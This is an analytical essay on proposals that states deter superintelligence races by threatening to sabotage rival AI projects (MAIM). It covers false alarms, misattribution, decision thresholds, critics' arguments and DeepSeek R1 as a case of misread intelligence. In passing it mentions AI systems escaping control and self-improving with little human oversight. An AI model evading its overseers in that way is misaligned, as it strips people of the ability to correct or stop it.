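# Misattribution and False Alarms When States Threaten to Sabotage Rival AI Projects

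## How a threat to sabotage can be triggered by mistake

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several strategists already write about AI projects much as an earlier generation wrote about nuclear arsenals. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence might gain an advantage its rivals could never reverse. To deter this, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close, through covert tampering, cyberattack or, in the last resort, missiles. In their view, if everyone believes the threats, no state will race to build superintelligence and the threats won't have to be carried out.

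The idea of deterring rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them has circulated since 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their claim as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and will use force to stop a rival racing to build advanced AI. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, urges US officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him putting physical infiltration and cyberattack ahead of bombs and missiles, which he thinks carry the most risk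 of escalation.

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects relies on intelligence analysts to decide from the outside which projects are dangerous, and they can be wrong.

### What analysts can see

States watching a rival's AI project usually look for a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, which often takes weeks and many thousands of chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only while states can see well into one another's projects and can damage them. They think both conditions probably hold today because frontier training takes so many advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

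Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) gives estimates that an Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts. Cheap weapons can also reach such sites. On 1 March 2026, in a war that was not about AI projects, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain.

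Satellite images can show a data center's halls, cooling plant and substation, but not what its chips compute. A site that trains a new model can therefore look much the same from above as one that uses a finished model to answer customers' questions.

### Pre-emptive and preventive action

A state acts pre-emptively when it responds to an attack it believes is imminent, and preventively when it strikes now at a threat it expects later. If officials learn that a rival will use a finished AI system tonight to shut down their power grid, and this afternoon they disable the data centre that runs it, their action is pre-emptive. Disabling a data centre because the model in training there might make the rival unbeatable in a year or two would be preventive. Sabotage meant to stop a race to superintelligence would nearly always be preventive.

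The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks matters in law. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) gives the usual account, that a state may strike first only when the other side has readied its forces for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. The example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive war, launched early while the military balance still favours the attacker, falls outside the rule. Governments still prefer the more respectable term, "pre-emptive". Israel used it for its 2026 attack on Iran, but Chatham House judged the attack preventive, partly because Israel had confirmed many months of planning.

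### Three kinds of mistake

A false alarm is the conclusion that a dangerous project or an attack exists when it does not. For example, analysts might report that a new site with its own gas turbines and half a gigawatt of demand is an attempt to build superintelligence, when it actually runs a chatbot and a video app. A missed detection is a failure to notice a dangerous project or an attack that does exist. For example, a rival might spread its training run over six commercial sites that analysts had long ago classified as cloud storage.

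Misattribution means blaming a real event on the wrong actor or cause. For example, a faulty update to cooling software could ruin a training run, and the owner, knowing that a rival has threatened this kind of sabotage, could blame the rival and retaliate. The mistaken attack would then come from the supposed victim. Covert sabotage makes this error more likely because a competent saboteur tries to make the damage look accidental, which gives owners reason to suspect sabotage in any accident. Theorists have formally modeled deterrence in cases where a victim cannot be sure who attacked.

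Such errors can enter at several points. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, borrows a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken: a state's intelligence services collect or miss a sign of enemy action, analysts interpret it rightly or wrongly, decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act, and the action they take may be the wrong one. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, warnings were collected but misread or not passed on. Army radar operators picked up the incoming Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the duty officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them without radioing the aircraft to check. The Navy had also not shared its war warning with the Army's intelligence section in Hawaii. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts a related failure, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the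 word", among the central dangers of an AI deterrence regime.

### A threat that rests on a forecast

Nuclear retaliation has a comparatively clear trigger, because a state's leaders know they have been attacked if nuclear weapons explode on its territory. The trigger is less clear under plans to launch on warning, since commanders would act on radar and satellite data before any warhead landed, and Cold War warning systems did produce false alarms. But even those commanders were judging whether an attack was already under way, and they would have known within the hour.

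A state that threatens sabotage has to act before anyone can prove the danger. The argument for such threats assumes that if the state waited for proof that its rival had superintelligence, the rival could already use the system to protect itself. The state's leaders therefore have to predict what a training run will produce, what the rival will do with the result, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it. Better satellites help little with these predictions, and even the people training the model may be uncertain about its capabilities.

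Wars usually give physical warning signs. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it moved troops towards the border and then set up field hospitals there, which Copple treats as the last stage of warning. Even so, France and Germany did not believe that Russia would invade. An AI project has no obvious equivalent of a field hospital. CNAS allows that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so there might be no clear moment when a rival crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and no outward sign that it had. Agreeing on that line would also be hard. Copple recalls US officers who spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" of an ordinary war and ended further apart than they began.

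### When attacking pays

Simple decision theory can show how sure a state should be before it attacks. Let p be the probability that a suspected project is real, meaning that it would produce the danger the state fears. Let L be the loss the state suffers if it ignores a real project, and C the loss it suffers if it attacks a harmless one, including the harm from any retaliation.

If the state holds back, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. If it attacks, it pays C when the project was harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Attacking is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, that is:

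p > C / (C + L)

If the two losses are equal, the state should attack only when the project is more likely real than not. The threshold drops to about 9% if L is ten times C, and to about 1% if L is a hundred times C.

The derivation assumes that the attack always works and that the attacker loses nothing by attacking a real project. Both assumptions make the case for attacking look stronger than it is. If L is still ten times C but the attack succeeds only half the time, the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%. If the attack always succeeds but the owner of a real project retaliates and the attacker loses eight times C, the threshold is 33%.

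Under this rule, people who disagree about sabotage are likely to disagree about L and C. Anyone who thinks national survival is at stake will set L very high, which pushes the threshold towards zero. Anyone who thinks a strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers will set C very high too, which raises the threshold again. Barnett and Scher, for instance, rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats. Stokes suggests, in the passage TechRadar quotes, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If he is right, C is small for that kind of sabotage, and a state could justify it to itself on very weak evidence. Holding back has dangers too, as *Against racing to AGI* grants that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race.

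### What one alarm is worth

The rule needs a value for p, and here intuition tends to go wrong. The numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose that 2% of a rival's large data centres house a real project. This is the base rate, the share that are dangerous before any particular evidence comes in. Suppose also that a check by intelligence analysts raises an alarm at 90% of real projects and, by mistake, at 5% of harmless sites. Out of 1,000 data centres:

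| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real project | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sites | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 are for real projects, so any one alarm has about a 27% chance of being right. A minister who hears that the method catches 90% of real projects may well suppose that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. The chance is much lower because harmless sites outnumber real projects by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless sites produces many false alarms.

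If L is ten times C, the rule's threshold is 9%. An alarm implies a 27% chance that a site is not harmless, so the state attacks all 67 sites. Forty-nine of those attacks, about 73%, hit harmless targets. On these assumptions a rational government would still attack, because it loses 49C by attacking the sites and would lose 18L, or 180C, by leaving them alone.

The result is sensitive to the base rate. At 10% instead of 2%, an alarm is correct about two times in three. At 0.2%, it is correct less than 4% of the time and no longer justifies an attack. Analysts can at least guess the base rate for nuclear weapons programmes from the historical record. Superintelligence has no such record, so two careful analysts could start from base rates fifty times apart and neither could prove the other wrong. If sabotage has small enough downsides for L to be a hundred times C, the threshold of 1% is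 below the assumed base rate of 2%, and a state has reason to sabotage a large data centre that nobody has checked.

### Second reports and repeated checks

One remedy is to gather more evidence. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, so a harmless site flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless site to be flagged by the second. Satellite images of a power line and intercepted talk among the engineers might come close to this. Of the sites that the first check flagged, the second flags about 16 of the 18 real projects and only two or three of the 49 harmless sites. The probability that a flagged site is a real project rises from 27% after one alarm to about 87% after two.

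A second report based on the same source adds nothing. If another agency reads the same photograph, or an ally passes on the word of the same informant, the report would have arrived whether the site was real or harmless, so the probability stays at 27%. Much real evidence is only partly independent. If half of the harmless sites that set off the first alarm also set off the second, because both methods react to the same unusual power supply, two alarms raise the probability to only about 40%.

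Sources can also mislead together when the people who read them share an assumption. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence relied on an informal checklist, known to insiders as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Copple describes how Egypt's yearly exercises near the Suez Canal also led Israeli analysts to expect a surge of troops there each year and to read it as routine. More reports of troops would not have corrected the error, because analysts read each one as part of the exercises. That error was a missed detection, but analysts who all believe that a rival is racing to superintelligence could raise a false alarm in the same way, by reading ambiguous reports as evidence of a race.

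States also check repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose analysts check one harmless data centre every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. With ten harmless sites, at least one false alarm in the year is close to certain.

A state could refuse to act until a second independent check confirms the alarm. In the example with 1,000 sites, that policy cuts the number of mistaken attacks from 49 to two or three, but raises the number of real projects the state misses from two to about four. If L is ten times C, the total loss falls from 69C to about 40C. The policy only helps if there is time for a second check. If officials believe that a training run will finish in three weeks and the next independent evidence will take two months, they must decide knowing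 only that the alarm has a 27% chance of being real.

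## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the 2025 proposal and its critics

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the case for MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They also wrote about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and about economic competition, but their critics have mostly focused on deterrence.

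### From survival to sabotage

Their argument begins with what rivals have to fear from a state close to building superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the system, it might use it to invent weapons nobody else can match, including ways of disabling other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system itself could endanger everyone. Either outcome would put the rivals' survival at risk, so competent managers or well-meaning owners would not reassure them much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

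A small lead might be enough to cause this fear. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors without human involvement. American and Chinese developers may be only months apart, but a developer whose research ran at machine speed could turn those months into a lead that its rivals never close. That developer would also be more likely to lose control of its AI systems, because so few people would be overseeing the work.

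Rivals would then rather sabotage the project than wait, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could do it. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its project while competitors caught up.

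If every government knows this, a government that seeks dominance must expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that MAIM already describes the position AI powers are in. In their view it needs no treaty, because states already have the means and motive to sabotage one another's projects.

That is evidence about what states could do, but their behaviour so far is harder to reconcile with MAIM. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ends its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) by asking why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also complain that Hendrycks and colleagues do not make clear whether they are predicting MAIM or recommending it.

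### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate in stages. A state would start with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It would then move to covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for bad luck, and then to cyberattacks that the victim can recognise as attacks. The next stage is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably not need. The last is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

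MIRI thinks an escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets an attacker try milder methods first when it is unsure whether they will work.

The ladder also changes how much evidence an attacker needs, because the threshold C/(C + L) falls as C, the loss from attacking a harmless project, shrinks relative to L, the loss from ignoring a dangerous one. If C equals L for a missile strike, the attacker should be at least 50% sure before it fires. If C is a hundredth of L for covert tampering, the attacker needs to be only about 1% sure. The ladder therefore reserves the most destructive attacks for the best evidence, as its proponents would want, but it also makes tampering worthwhile on almost no evidence. A victim that discovers the tampering can tell that someone has started climbing the ladder, but not how sure the attacker was.

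### Beliefs that could be wrong

A false belief at almost any step of this argument could lead to an attack. The most obvious mistake is to think that a rival is close to superintelligence when it isn't. Critics doubt that states can judge a rival's progress well enough, and this is the main concern of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

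A state could also identify a rival's project correctly and still be wrong to attack it, because it overestimated what the project would lead to. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why the first state to build superintelligence might not dominate the rest. Capabilities may keep advancing gradually, as they did from 2022 to 2025, so that no state gets far ahead. A rival could steal the finished model. Nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate, whatever their opponent's AI could do. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or weapons at a reasonable cost, and might fail to.

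Officials might also wrongly believe that they have little time left to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. An official who accepts the shorter estimate has to attack on early and ambiguous signs, because there may be no later signs.

The target can also misjudge a threat. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, and Delaney notes in his review of the debate that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. If Washington made that mistake, China would attack a project whose owners had never believed they were in danger.

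### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and ask whether AI sabotage shares them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of a weapon | Missing, because AI progress is gradual |
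| The victim sees the attack coming | Missing, because developers could hide or disperse a project, and outsiders could misjudge a visible one |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications |
| The victim's ability to retaliate survives | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Unclear, because owners can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere |
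| Weapons do not launch themselves | Unclear, because advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this criticism is irrelevant. MAD deters by threatening retaliation, while under MAIM a state attacks an AI project as soon as it sees an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. The risk of sabotage can also deter a developer even if it would never learn who was responsible. They add that MAD has worked although its assumptions have not always fit reality.

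This is a good answer to the objections about retaliation, but it does not help with the first two rows of the table. A state that intends to strike before its rival has done anything to it needs a clear red line and a clear view of its rival's activities more than a state that waits for an attack. MAD also gives leaders a powerful reason to doubt a warning, since launching on a false alarm would destroy their own country. Under MAIM, states are supposed to attack first, and the lower rungs of the escalation ladder have few consequences for the attacker.

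The owners of a failed training run also have to consider who, if anyone, attacked it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia cannot compete in AI any other way. American officials who had spent years preparing for Chinese sabotage could easily blame China for a Russian attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja call attacks on rival AI projects "preemption" and compare them to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "preventive sabotage", which fits the usual definitions better because preemption means acting against an imminent threat. Calling a danger imminent makes an attack easier to justify, but it doesn't give officials better evidence that the danger exists.

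### Would the threat stop anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would work. A government that gives in loses its superintelligence programme, which is much the same as what it would lose if it carried on and its rivals sabotaged the programme, so it might as well carry on.

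A little algebra shows when they are right. Let V be what a state gains by finishing the programme, K what it loses by giving the programme up or having it wrecked, D any further damage that comes with an attack, and q the chance that rivals attack successfully. Giving up pays −K. Carrying on pays (1 − q)V − q(K + D). Carrying on is therefore better when:

(1 − q)(V + K) > qD

If D is zero, a state should try to finish whenever sabotage has any chance of failing (q below 1). If D is a tenth of V + K, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 91% of the time. If D equals V + K, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than half the time.

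MIRI argues that q is likely to be low. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. The MIRI essayist had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberwar or missile strikes halted AI development, but concedes that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face real losses.

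Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that success will not be worth the consequences. If sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to rely on punishment. MIRI thinks MAIM would shift from denial to punishment, which means attacking things other than the AI project, and that this carries a much higher risk of escalation.

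Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, would steer developers towards safer ones. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less money for research. This argument is plausible, but it is more modest than the claim that a state must expect to lose its project before completion.

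False alarms weaken the threat as well. Suppose that a state which gives up its programme still faces a chance f that a rival attacks it by mistake, with the same further damage D. Giving up now pays −K − fD, and carrying on is better when:

(1 − q)(V + K) > (q − f)D

When D equals V + K and there are no false alarms, sabotage has to work more than 50% of the time for the threat to deter. If a rival makes monthly checks, as in the earlier example, and attacks at any alarm, f is about 46% over a year and sabotage has to work more than 73% of the time. If f is as large as q, a state is in as much danger after giving up its project as before, so the threat gives it no reason to stop. The numbers are invented, but false alarms raise the required success rate whatever numbers are used. A government that is quick to attack on weak evidence therefore gives its rivals less reason to stop.

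### Red lines

MIRI regards the lack of clear red lines as the main flaw in MAIM. A useful line is one that a state must cross to do what its rivals fear, and that the rivals can monitor and explain. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems at work. MIRI replies that this leaves hardly any margin for error, because the dangerous process would already be under way. A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to provoke anyone, a tactic known as salami slicing, by giving AI systems slightly more of the research with each new version.

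Drawing the line earlier causes other problems. AI systems tend to improve at many things at once, so a model built to be good at programming would probably be better at AI research too. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can add capabilities after training it. Foreign analysts would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state must threaten to enforce a line that it cannot monitor without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add verification later. That avoids the circularity, but states would be making threats on the poorest evidence in the early years, before they had much practice at reading one another's projects.

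The two men do not accept that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify what they mean by talking, and if talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that the target had crossed a line.

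The cyberattack example is awkward for MAIM's proponents. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, in the 2018 American nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack. If vague nuclear threats do protect American infrastructure, they may also protect American data centres from the attacks on which MAIM relies.

Delaney's defence of ambiguity is better. He points out that NATO has no published rule on exactly when it will shoot down an intruding Russian jet, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen. But a Russian pilot at least knows which country he is flying over, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a foreign government thinks it has crossed a line.

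Sabotage can send a message only if the target notices it and knows who did it. A target that mistakes covert tampering for an equipment fault receives no message, and one that blames the wrong country draws the wrong conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja can say that the threat deters without attribution, or that early attacks communicate a state's limits, but the second claim requires attribution.

### How likely the regime is

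Delaney puts rough odds on the argument, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader in AI. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

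Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The product leaves out this outcome, which matters more for the danger of mistakes. His figures are personal judgments, and they cover only attacks that follow from a sincere and specific fear about superintelligence. The risk of a strike on a harmless project would be additional.

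Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but their most general defence of MAIM is that the race to superintelligence creates this risk and that MAIM would reduce it through escalation ladders, talks and inspections. That would be a strong reply if sabotage were bound to happen anyway. If its chance is about 42%, as Delaney's odds imply (0.7 × 0.6), persuading governments to prepare for it could make it more likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and they think MAIM could work only if that changed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both sides therefore agree that MAIM depends partly on what governments come to believe, so recommending it affects whether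 it comes to exist.

### Proposals since 2025

RAND researchers have since looked for alternatives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned on how an AGI race might affect stability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry and its supporting systems resilient enough that the United States would not have to win the race or slow it down.

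Resilience would reduce mistaken attacks if it made governments less afraid of a rival's success. A government that expects to survive coming second has a smaller L. If L falls from ten times C to equal C, the confidence the government needs before attacking rises from 9% to 50%.

Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable. They say that a rival that hardens its sites and rejects talks despite milder pressure has given "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. The refusal to talk may be evidence of such intentions, but the hardening is weak evidence, because a state that merely feared sabotage would do the same, and the threat of sabotage gives every state that fear.

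Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS returned to the idea of intervention. Besides the exercise on stopping China, he recommends better methods of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. An American analyst who assumed that China was racing as hard as American companies could therefore start with too high a base rate.

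At an online event about the report, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify disrupting a Chinese project. This account comes from press reports, including Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays the South China Morning Post's reporting. Stokes's suggestion is probably the most useful in the debate for preventing mistakes, since officials who set a standard of evidence before a crisis will find it harder to lower it during one. But they might settle on a list of signs and then miss any others, as Israeli analysts did before the 1973 war.

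Chinese state media took the discussion as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and emphasizes the think tank's links to past American officials. It quotes Stokes saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and presents this ordinary description of policy research as a confession that the aim was always to influence policy. A nationalist newspaper is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think, but intelligence officers also read think-tank reports and have to decide whether a plan describes an exercise or an attack.

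### Data centres hit in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 show that a state at war will target commercial data centres. Wildeford and Delaney's description of such strikes as beyond the pale no longer holds in wartime. The attacks also support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that large data centres are hard to protect.

The attacks are much weaker evidence that MAIM deters anyone. Iran had no nuclear weapons, was already at war, and was not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A peacetime Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would be a very different decision. The attacks also did not test whether bombing could delay a leading AI project, whose owners could shift work to other sites.

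TechRadar says, without giving a source, that the Iranian strikes knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline. If so, Iran had a conventional military reason for the strikes. Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial cloud services, and the buildings that host these services may also hold chips that train AI models. Delaney says that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. In such a war, China might bomb a data centre to cut off an American military service, and Washington could mistake the attack for the start of a campaign against American AI projects and strike China's in response.

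## DeepSeek R1: what outsiders can see of an AI project

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund had spun off less than two years earlier, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. On published tests it came close to o1, which OpenAI had announced the previous September. Investors sold off technology shares. *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, takes its title from the investor Marc Andreessen's description of the release. Although nobody threatened to attack DeepSeek over R1, which was nowhere near superintelligence, American officials misjudged a rival's AI project even though much of the evidence was public.

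Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, infers that the intelligence agencies had done only initial research on the company, though it acknowledges that their secrecy makes this hard to know. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024. Oxford Analytica, a consultancy, thinks DeepSeek was also fairly new to policymakers in Beijing, so even a spy in a Chinese ministry might have had little to report.

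Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with national security agencies, said that before the company released its first reasoning model, it told officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek caught up five months later. OpenAI had the timing right but had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first.

Outsiders could see signs of DeepSeek's work from 2023, when Chinese media ran admiring profiles that described its ambition to build AGI and its large new offices. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year towards computing. Most of the techniques behind R1 were public too. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* traces them through DeepSeek's 2024 papers, including a method for cutting the memory a model needs while it answers. DeepSeek released R1's base model,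 V3, in December 2024 with a detailed account of its training.

These signs are easier to pick out in hindsight. To judge their significance at the time, analysts would have needed to know how many other Chinese start-ups had flattering profiles, new offices and city subsidies but never built anything like R1.

### Correcting the first claims

Much of the shock came from a reported cost of about $6 million. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the whole cost of building the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's spending at about $1.6 billion for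 servers and $944 million to operate them.

Others suspected that DeepSeek was lying about the $6 million figure. Epoch AI checked it by estimating the computation needed to train a model of V3's published design on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), and found the figure plausible, even slightly high. DeepSeek probably reported it honestly, but it covered less than most people assumed.

Claims about the chips went wrong in the other direction. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told Fortune (2025) that he doubted DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Alexandr Wang, who co-authored the MAIM proposal two months later, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, guesses that he was relying on a post by Dylan Patel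 that credited DeepSeek with over 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H100 and the weaker H800. Patel and colleagues then estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 Hoppers, of which about 10,000 were H100s. If Stratechery's guess is right, Wang counted all the Hoppers as H100s and gave about five times Patel's figure.

DeepSeek released more figures in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. The reasoning stage that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the reasoning stage, more than three times DeepSeek's figure. The company also admitted for the first time that it owned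 A100s, another restricted chip, and had used them in preparatory experiments.

The dispute over H100s continued in June 2025. According to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, U.S. official says* (2025), an unnamed State Department official claimed that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of the chips but would not say whether DeepSeek's alleged attempts to evade export controls had succeeded. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

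### Signs and their innocent explanations

Chip purchases are the easiest sign of an AI project to count, but they don't reliably show what the chips are for. DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, two years before it spun the company off. Patel and colleagues think the two still share chips for trading, research, training and answering customers' queries. A company might also stockpile chips because it expects export controls to tighten.

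Purchase records may put the chips in the wrong country. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that smugglers shipped Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China from data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, after the sites had passed inspection. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both buyers had Chinese owners, though ownership does not show what a company does with its chips. Import counts also miss a growing part of China's supply. The *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a congressional committee by a Brookings Institution fellow, states that Chinese-made chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

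Buildings and power supplies are harder to conceal. A June 2025 report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, described in The Washington Times, gave the addresses, status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres. Size estimates are less certain. Researchers estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven American and Chinese sites, including 295 megawatts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Help Net Security. It reports no margin of error for that figure, and the researchers call their forecasts "notional".

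An analyst who knew a site's exact chip count still could not tell how much training the site could do. The researchers assumed that delivered computing power would be 10% below the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical maximum while training V3. The two measures are not identical, but an analyst who applied the 10% assumption to V3 would overestimate its training computation about fourfold.

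Buildings that look suspicious can also do ordinary work. Strider's report describes an AI centre about 30 yards underwater off Hainan, whose backers include companies under American sanctions and organisations with military ties. The centre supports chat assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. Whether an analyst focused on the location and backers or on the chat assistants would depend on whether they already suspected a secret programme or assumed a commercial service.

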